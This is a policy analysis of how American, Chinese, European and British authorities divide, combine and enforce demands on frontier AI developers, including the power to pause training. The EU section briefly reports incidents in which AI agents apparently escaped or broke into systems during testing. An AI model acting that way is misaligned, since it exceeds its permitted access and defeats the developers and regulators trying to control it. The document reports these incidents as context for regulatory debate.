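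| Policy on fines | Expected cost of silence | Cost of confessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each authority collects its own fine | 0.4 × 300 = 120 | 300 |
| One shared fine, but only for companies that confess | 0.4 × 300 = 120 | 100 |
| One shared fine for everyone | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 100 |

A policy against piling on, which limits the combined fines from several authorities for the same violation, can encourage developers to disclose violations, but only if it treats companies that hide them more harshly. If each authority still collects its own fine, a developer has too little assurance that confessing will reduce its penalty. If companies that hid a violation also get the discount, the threat of a larger penalty for staying silent is too weak.

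The Justice Department's version is only a partial safeguard. It binds only the department's own lawyers, leaves them plenty of discretion and gives companies no right they can enforce in court. A state attorney general can ignore it. It also deals with money, while a developer may be more afraid of losing the right to offer a model. Authorities can reduce a fine to account for one already imposed, but they can't offset a ban that way.

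### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

In the spring of 2026 a White House team spent months negotiating an executive order on advanced AI. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, and an early version would have made this compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign the draft in May but abandoned it.

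According to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles told others that David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until March, had persuaded the president against the order in a last-minute call. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were both surprised and unhappy. Trump's public explanation was that the order might weaken America's lead over China (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Wiles and Bessent then urged him to accept a reduced version, and he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

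The episode shows a weakness of central direction. The officials had negotiated early and at length, as Freeman and Rossi recommend, but one adviser could undo their agreement with a phone call. Developers learned that a White House position might not be final even after a signing date was set.

The signed text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) jointly responsible for the testing arrangements. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, and the process has four parts:

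1. The agencies create a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold for concern.
2. The NSA's director decides where that threshold lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
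4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners.

The NSA's director is not required to consult Commerce on the threshold. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce manages the reviews in practice and has already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This arrangement resembles PPD-41 in that the NSA leads one task and Commerce another, but the order does not assign Commerce its task. A developer that wanted to know whether its model had passed would reasonably ask both agencies.

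The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order also left "covered" undefined and the agencies' technical roles unclear. Since the tests are classified, officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks wrote that the White House meant the order for big jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for "incremental version numbers of existing models". Within weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The name suggests a small update, but a source compared the model's abilities to Mythos's. A company that had relied on Sacks's description might not have expected that request.

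The cut from 90 days to 30 reduced C, the cost of complying. Sacks called it "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. The reduction matters because the request has no stated penalty. Under the compliance formula, a developer that expects no punishment for refusing has reason to cooperate only if C is zero or cooperation brings some benefit.

The order's best-known promise is that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or prior clearance for new models, but this covers only the section on testing. Under other clauses, agencies keep their existing legal powers and nobody gains a right they can enforce against the government. Commerce therefore did not break the promise when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, although a developer might well have thought it did.

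Some critics also worried about officials' role in choosing partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The fear is that a developer could be punished after complying, because joining the programme gives officials influence over which customers get its best model first.

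Treasury also got the job of running a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about software flaws and fix them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically asked for money for this in its next budget. Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. Each instruction was reasonable, but together they gave more offices a reason to contact the same few companies.

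### The accord and the task force

On September 29 the White House got six companies to sign a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring describes four layers in the accord: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the promises "morally binding". The accord says that turning them into law may make sense "over time", and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking them.

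The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. Agreements between competitors on how to behave can violate antitrust law, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The White House can encourage the meetings but can't stop a private lawsuit, so a developer could be held liable for doing what one part of the government wants.

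Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once ran the SEC, leads it. The other three leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they answer to Trump and Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

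The group includes most of the quarrelling offices. Curi places Bessent and Wiles among those who favour some oversight, and Sacks and Michael among those who fear that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition. Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, now helps to lead the group that will shape policy towards the company. Anthropic might see this as a chance to settle with its main opponent in government, or as a reason to expect little from settling with anyone else.

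Clayton is supposed to bring the same order to AI policy that he brings to the intelligence agencies. Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence some control over those agencies' budgets and staff. Freeman and Rossi cite a congressional report that called these powers "arguably unrivaled" among coordinators. But the powers don't extend to Commerce's export-control bureau or the FTC, where Clayton has to rely on persuasion and the president's support.

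That support may be hard to keep. The *Journal* reported that White House officials told AI executives it was difficult to build consensus while chief executives kept calling Trump directly. Shortly before the task force was created, Google's Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body to set standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk separately told Trump that they disliked the idea, and he did not agree to it. The officials could fairly complain that the industry, whose chief executives were divided, was also sending mixed messages.

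The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, so its report should arrive in the first half of February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force began by commissioning a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them. When Sacks left the czar's post, he became co-chair of a White House technology council, apparently this one, so his faction may strongly influence the evidence that both factions will use.

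Kupor says he will first consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and he expects Clayton to follow the intelligence agencies closely. Clayton has talked about reviewing existing law and what Congress could add. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton's model is finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. El Cronista also noted, a day after the announcement, that nothing published gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

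It has at least set dates for the companies. Officials met all six signatories on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls, including ones that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
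| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January a reporter can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The quality of the minimum standards will be harder to check because the announcement leaves out what they must contain and who will judge them. None of the listed steps would require a company to pause training or disclose its compute.

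At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three security offices had used those words the day before. Shared wording is better than having each office describe the danger separately, but developers learn little more from the repetition.

### Testers who report to the White House

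PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes CAISSI as an independent division of Commerce whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If this arrangement means that the testers, the White House and Commerce's leaders all see the same results, it might make them less likely to give a developer different answers about its model.

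Informal White House involvement in testing could make the results less believable. A developer that suspects a political office can influence the findings has less reason to treat a pass as evidence that its model is safe, and may see a failure as punishment. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any test result, but the informality is still a problem because a company can't tell who saw its confidential data or who had a say in the conclusion.

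A public written agreement would be a better way to share results. It could specify which White House office receives them and when, and leave the technical judgement to CAISI. The Administrative Conference recommended publishing such agreements for much the same reason.

### Subpoenas for companies that had made promises

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported soon afterwards that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the accord and had for years voluntarily let the government test their models.

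Ferguson chairs the commission that is investigating the companies and helps lead the task force that is asking for their cooperation. Despite his two roles, the investigation does not contradict the accord, which never promised immunity and which the companies signed after the investigation had begun. If a one-page pledge could end an inquiry into past incidents, companies could sign one to escape investigation.

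The subpoenas' effect on assurance depends on why the companies received them. If the commission would have investigated them whether or not they cooperated with the White House, the expected harm from an investigation is the same either way and doesn't affect the decision to cooperate. If cooperation makes an investigation more likely or more damaging, p_c rises. For example, the commission might use an incident report a developer wrote for CAISSI, or an audit the developer commissioned under the accord.

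Signing may also create a new legal risk. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as a deceptive practice, most often over privacy. A developer that announces an external audit and then skips it could face a case it would have avoided by not promising one. This risk gives the voluntary accord some force. Kupor presents that as an advantage, telling Axios that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. But the risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the promises as vague as possible.

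The commission could reduce that problem without dropping its investigation. It could say publicly that it won't open a case based on reports made under the accord, unless a company lied or hid a serious danger. Or it could promise to count prompt disclosure in a company's favour, as the Justice Department's policy does. The FTC has announced neither policy, and its chairman would be well placed to suggest one.

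### What can be judged before February

The administration has relied mostly on tools that the president can adopt quickly and drop just as quickly.

| Tool | Use with frontier developers by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Consultation | Required for the NSA's threshold, but not before an export-control letter |
| Written agreement between agencies | None published on who may order what |
| Joint rule | None |
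| Direction by the president | An executive order, the accord, the task force and informal reporting by CAISSI |
| One decision that binds every agency, as in CFIUS | None |
| A lead agency for each task, as in PPD-41 | In part: the NSA for the threshold, Treasury for the clearinghouse, Commerce for reviews in practice |
| Credit for penalties paid elsewhere | Only the Justice Department's general policy |

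Some of the gaps have good explanations. Joint rules take a long time, and models change within months. A committee like CFIUS would need a statute, and Trump has said the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president". A written agreement needs neither a statute nor a long procedure, so its absence is harder to excuse. Commerce, the Pentagon and the NSA could agree in a few pages to consult each other before acting against a model and name one official who can tell the developer that the matter is closed.

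It is too early to say whether the task force has made the agencies more consistent. Kupor told Axios that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win, but people who agree on that can still disagree about holding back a particular model. A better test will come when another model alarms one agency and not the others. Until then, outsiders can check whether the companies meet the December and January dates, and whether any agency makes a new demand without the task force.

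Kupor has also suggested that the group may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That could work reasonably well if each had a clear task, as agencies do under PPD-41. Developers would still need to know whether the other agencies would honour a settlement with one of them.

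## How do China, the European Union and the United Kingdom divide and combine their demands?

American agencies can't yet promise a developer that if it settles with one of them, the others will honour the settlement. The European Union has given most of the power over general-purpose models to a single office. In China the national leadership can make every agency follow the same position, but a company may have to act before it learns what the leadership wants. Britain's testers see many of the most advanced models before release, but they can't order a developer to do anything.

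### A suggestion to Didi

Didi runs China's largest ride-hailing service, and its records show where hundreds of millions of people travel. In the weeks before its 2021 share sale in New York, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, raised concerns about the security of Didi's network and the sensitivity of its maps. They advised the company to delay the sale until it had finished a thorough internal review, according to newspaper accounts summarised by Fortune (2021). A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore dates the first request earlier, to around April.

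The CAC had not forbidden the listing, but Didi was also receiving other messages about it. A person close to the regulators said they had "approved in principle" but wanted the data problems resolved, according to Caixin Global's *How Didi's rush to raise funds in US backfired* (2021). Didi did not know whether it needed permission from the securities regulator, and warned that it could face sanctions if permission was required. The Diplomat's *Under pressure from China's authorities, Didi is delisting* (2021) relays rumours that officials wanted the company to list in Hong Kong instead.

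So Didi had received a suggestion with no deadline or stated penalty, while its investors were pressing for a big payout. It listed on June 30 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened an investigation, and that Sunday it ordered downloads of the app to stop, Euronews (2021) reported. On July 16, CAC officials moved into Didi's offices and brought officials from six other agencies: the police, the state security ministry, the tax authority, the market regulator and the ministries for transport and natural resources.

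Didi's shares fell by about 80% in the months after the listing, according to bad.technology's *DiDi Lists on NYSE Without Data Regulator Sign-Off*. In December the company announced it would leave the New York exchange. In 2022 the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than a quarter of what Didi had raised. Its main app did not return to Chinese app stores until January 2023.

It is still unclear whether Didi defied the government. A regulatory source told the South China Morning Post that the company had pushed ahead without full clearance (*Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing*), while Didi said it had not known about the security review beforehand. Both could be true, because a company can know that officials would prefer a delay without knowing what they will do if it goes ahead.

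Officials stated the demand clearly only after the Didi case. Since February 2022, a rule that the CAC issued with twelve other agencies has required any internet platform holding personal data on more than a million users to pass a security review before it lists abroad.

### Why Chinese agencies wait and then overshoot

Law professor Angela Zhang describes China's system for regulating tech as hierarchical, volatile and fragile in the Tech Policy Press interview *How China regulates tech*. Her book *High Wire* (2024) explains how these features produce sudden crackdowns.

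While the leadership wants an industry to grow, an agency that regulates it strictly may take the blame for slowing a national priority. Agencies therefore hold back, and problems accumulate. Once the leadership shows displeasure, leniency starts to look disloyal. Agencies then compete to show their zeal and expand their authority, and together they go further than the leadership may have intended. The leadership is slow to learn of the damage, because few officials want to report that a favoured policy is going wrong. When it does find out, it eases the pressure and the agencies hold back again. Investors who have lived through one of these swings find it hard to trust the next period of calm, which is part of what Zhang means by fragility.

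The months before Didi's listing fit this account fairly well. President Xi Jinping had personally stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, in November 2020. By the following spring the antitrust regulator was questioning Didi and other technology companies. Fortune notes that the CAC had not been prominent in that campaign, but it took the lead against Didi within two days of the listing.

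The Didi case doesn't fit Zhang's mechanism perfectly, since the CAC warned the company beforehand rather than simply waiting for a cue. Its officials may also have had an ordinary worry about data reaching American regulators. Outsiders rarely know what the leadership told an agency, so the evidence for Zhang's mechanism comes more from the pattern of events than from records of the decisions.

If Zhang is right, the chances of punishment by different Chinese agencies rise and fall together. In a relaxed period, a company can ignore a mild suggestion fairly safely (p_r is low). During a crackdown, satisfying one agency does little to restrain the others, so p_c rises along with p_r. A company would learn more from the leadership's attitude to its industry than from the wording of any one letter. According to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang thought regulators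 were being rather lax on AI to give Chinese firms an advantage over American and European ones. The article also describes repeated cycles of easing and tightening, so the leniency may not last.

### Chips, chatbots and a missing law

In 2025, Chinese officials made a more precise informal demand about Nvidia's chips. In July the US government let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export rules. The CAC summoned Nvidia at the end of the month over supposed security flaws. In August, according to press reports, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia model, the RTX Pro 6000D. That same week the market regulator announced a preliminary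 finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law.

No agency published a ban, but the guidance named particular chips, the agencies all discouraged buying them, and companies had already seen what happened to Didi. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. It partly blamed competition in China, so the guidance may not explain the whole shortfall.

Guidance on chips affects training even though it doesn't mention training. A developer that can't buy the best chips has to use weaker Chinese ones, rent computing abroad or train less.

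Seven Chinese agencies jointly issued rules for chatbots and similar services, which took effect in August 2023. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published on its own that April would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The joint rules instead require providers to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy. They also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they give officials no grounds for halting a training run. The signatories included the planning, science and industry ministries, which had more reason than the CAC to worry about holding the industry back.

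Agencies that issue a joint text still enforce it separately, each within its own area, so a developer has to satisfy several agencies under a single set of rules.

China had no general AI law in late 2026. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with an article on AI that provides for research support and better risk monitoring. It does not specify who could order a developer to stop training.

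### One European office for the models

Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to its AI Office. National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on those models. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, Spanish officials supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises Claude.

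An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved more of the supervision to Brussels from July 27, 2026. Under Article 75, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office now alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts. The amendments let the office inspect premises and impose penalties that grow until a company complies, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

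A national authority in one of the EU's 27 member states can't restrict ChatGPT alone if it suspects a breach of the Act. It sends the AI Office a reasoned request, and within four months the office must announce that it will act or explain why it won't. Before the office bans a system from a country's market, it must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers over models increase by stages. Officials can demand documents, then evaluate the model with access to its source code, and finally require changes. Article 93 (European Commission) lets them "request" that a developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover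 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

The fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the maximum fine equals only 1% of its current sales. Losing the European market would usually be a more serious threat.

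Article 93 also lets a developer offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. This assurance resembles the safe harbour that a cleared foreign investment gets in the United States, but it covers only the AI Act. National data protection authorities can still order a developer to stop processing personal data under privacy law. Italy's authority gave OpenAI such an order in 2023, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. The Commission can also act under other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images from its chatbot, Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

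None of the listed measures mentions stopping a training run. The Commission could try to demand a pause as a way of reducing risk. But the Act exempts research, and a developer could continue training in California by offering to keep the finished model out of Europe.

### Four months of enforcement

The new powers had some influence before the Commission could use them. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, and that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that it could insist on access after August. OpenAI had already offered access to its own model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

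The powers took effect on August 2, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

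The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic made the Commission's oversight more urgent. On September 11, Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and sent more questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

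Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on December 6 the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing their replies. Both breaches happened during testing, so the companies may invoke the research exemption. People familiar with the plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. This question matters for a pause because most of what a pause would stop also happens before release.

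The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice". A developer can easily reconcile this with talk of recalls, because the same office leads the dialogue and decides when it has failed. A developer that receives letters from Commerce and the NSA has no similar way to reconcile them.

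It is uncertain whether the Commission would withdraw a leading American model. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety when Virkkunen gave the figures reported by Agence Europe. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Because the Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, developers have not faced a public dispute between a safety office and a trade office. But the Commission still has to resolve that conflict internally, and a developer may well expect it to put trade first.

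### Britain's access by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and has no statutory right to see them. Developers cooperate mainly because the institute is good at testing and gives their safeguards expert scrutiny. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has also applied mild pressure by saying that Britain could legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every leading Western model.

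That access depended on Washington as well as the companies. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting any organisation outside the United States test it first. Later that month the White House cyber director's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official calling this the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had finished first.

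On October 12, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident the testing would continue but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute can't fine a developer that refuses it access, and it has even less power over a White House official who asks the developer to refuse.

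Several British regulators do have legal powers, though for other purposes. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces privacy law, the Competition and Markets Authority deals with monopolies, Ofcom regulates online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms. The first three founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The four regulators publish a shared work plan, compare research and try to find conflicts between their rules before companies do. In a pilot that began in 2024, a company with a new AI or digital product could submit one question and get a combined answer from all of them.

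That makes official messages clearer, but the forum has no power to decide for its members. Its combined answers were informal advice, so a company could not rely on them to settle a question. The forum also can't act where none of its members has the power to. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that Ofcom admitted in early 2026 that it lacked power over the Grok images because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots, and that ministers then asked Parliament for wider powers. After the summer's break-ins, the privacy regulator told Reuters it was "monitoring developments closely" (quoted in ITPro's *Reports*). None of the forum's four members is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to train.

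A House of Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay releases and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the institute would supply technical evidence but have no enforcement role. This separation might help the institute's testers stay on good terms with developers, though companies would presumably share less once a test result could lead to a ban.

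The UK government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, introduced one in September that would ban artificial superintelligence, but it lacks government support and backbench bills rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Members of the House of Lords have tried to use a cybersecurity bill to give the institute statutory powers and create a single cyber regulator. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government is rejecting the single regulator. Ministers plan their own amendments on reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

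### Comparing the three

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order a developer to act | Several agencies, each in its own area | The Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models | Existing regulators, but not on frontier safety |
| Who else may speak | The national leadership, often indirectly | National AI and privacy authorities | Ministers and the AI Security Institute; in practice, the White House |
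| What happens when they differ | The leadership can impose a line, perhaps late | The AI Office decides under the AI Act; other laws still apply | Each regulator decides for itself after consulting the others |
| Assurance for a developer that complies | Little that binds other agencies | Commitments that can close a case under the AI Act | Informal advice |
| Power to pause training | No published procedure | Not expressly | None; a committee has proposed it |

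These systems differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute their results to the number of offices. Didi could not leave China because its main business was there, while an American developer can keep a model out of Europe. EU and UK regulators deal mostly with companies that also answer to the US government, a problem that an American version of the AI Office would not have. The European record under the rules for general-purpose models covers only four months and includes no fines or withdrawal orders.

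Comparing Didi with the Nvidia guidance may be more useful, because the political system was the same in both cases. Didi received a vague suggestion to delay its listing, saw signs of approval from elsewhere, and went ahead. Four years later, several agencies gave consistent guidance against buying named chips, and companies did not place large orders. But the companies in 2025 knew what had happened to Didi, which may explain their caution as much as the clearer guidance does.

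## Should one office hold the power to stop a developer?

The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn through a single office. No American agency has a power written for that purpose, so Congress can still choose who would hold one. It could give the power to one office, as the EU did, or divide it so that no single official can shut down a company.

### The case for one office

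An emergency order is delayed when nobody is sure who should send it. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for passing urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that in its first year CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. Because CRITIC carried warnings rather than decisions, it is stronger evidence for a single channel than for a single decision-maker.

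A late order to stop training may achieve little. Barnett argues that once a company has trained a dangerous model, others may be unable to verify that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model.

Giving the power to one office would also keep the government's demands in a single record. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) points out that officials gave Anthropic their evidence orally in June 2026, and the two sides still disagree about what the officials said. If a single office had to put every demand in writing, a judge could see what it had asked for and when.

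A single office also makes responsibility easier to assign. Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five officials and puts none of them in charge, and the directive that took Anthropic's models offline came from a sixth, the Commerce Secretary. South Korean law spreads power more widely, letting the head of any central agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this arrangement could work in a real emergency. Each agency head could reasonably expect another to act.

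Finally, one office can settle for the whole government if the law makes its settlement bind the other offices. That is why the developer complied in the three-office example.

Defenders of divided power can answer that a single office may be slow or wrong. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on March 13. European passengers therefore did not have to depend on the FAA's decision. Foreign regulators can't halt a training run in Texas, so it has no such backup.

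A single office could also threaten a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June directive "a standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. But dividing power protects a company only where one office needs another's agreement. The Pentagon and then Commerce acted against Anthropic within four months, each under its own statutes.

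The NSA has experts in codebreaking and CAISI has experts in model testing, and no single office could easily hire both. But those experts can give evidence without having the power to issue orders, so the need for specialist knowledge is a weaker argument for dividing that power among agencies than it first appears.

### What a second office might catch

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought this redundancy explained why airliners are reliable, and he applied the idea to government. In an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error, according to a passage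 in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

An office with the power to stop training can miss a dangerous run or halt a safe one. Suppose three offices judge independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous runs and wants to stop 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs that stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One office decides | 20% | 10% |
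| Any of the three may stop a run | 0.8% | 27% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10% | 2.8% |
| One office stops the run; at least one of the others must confirm | 23% | 10% for a few days, 1.9% after that |

Landau's argument fits the second row best. Spare offices almost never let a dangerous run through, but they stop more than a quarter of the safe ones. A two-thirds vote lets through fewer dangerous runs and stops fewer safe ones than a single office does, but it can't act until the vote is held. The last rule acts as fast as a single office and misses only slightly more dangerous runs, and when it wrongly stops a safe run, the stop usually ends within days.

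Wrongful stops deserve this much attention because dangerous runs may be rare. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, more than nine in ten of a single office's stops would halt safe runs. With confirmation, about seven in ten of the stops that last would halt safe runs.

These gains depend on the three offices making independent judgments. If all three rely on the same NSA report, they will repeat its mistakes and do no better than one office would.

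Unlike the parts of an aeroplane, offices also react to each other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that have their own aims and choose how hard to work. In that model, duplication can help politicians whose agencies do not share their goals. It helps less if even one agency does share them, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the effort to the others.

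### Is it harder to capture two regulators than one?

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a different reason for dividing power. They assume that regulators may hide what they find in return for favours from the company, such as money or a future job. A government can prevent this by rewarding regulators for honest reports at least as well as the company would reward them for staying silent. In their model, splitting the monitoring between regulators can lower the cost of those rewards.

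Suppose, for example, that a developer has two secrets, a dangerous ability and poor security. Keeping both secret is worth 40 to the company, and keeping only one is worth 10. An office that discovers both could sell its silence for up to 40, so the government would have to make honesty worth 40 to the office.

If a different office investigates each secret instead, neither office knows what the other has found. One office's silence is worth 30 to the company if the other secret stays hidden, but only 10 if the other secret comes out. An office that wants to be sure the company will accept can therefore ask for no more than 10 for its silence. The government has to make honesty worth 10 to each office, or 20 in total.

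The result holds only when regulators make "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. That seems plausible for a cautious official, since a company that refuses an improper offer can expose whoever made it. A bolder official might risk a refusal and ask for 30.

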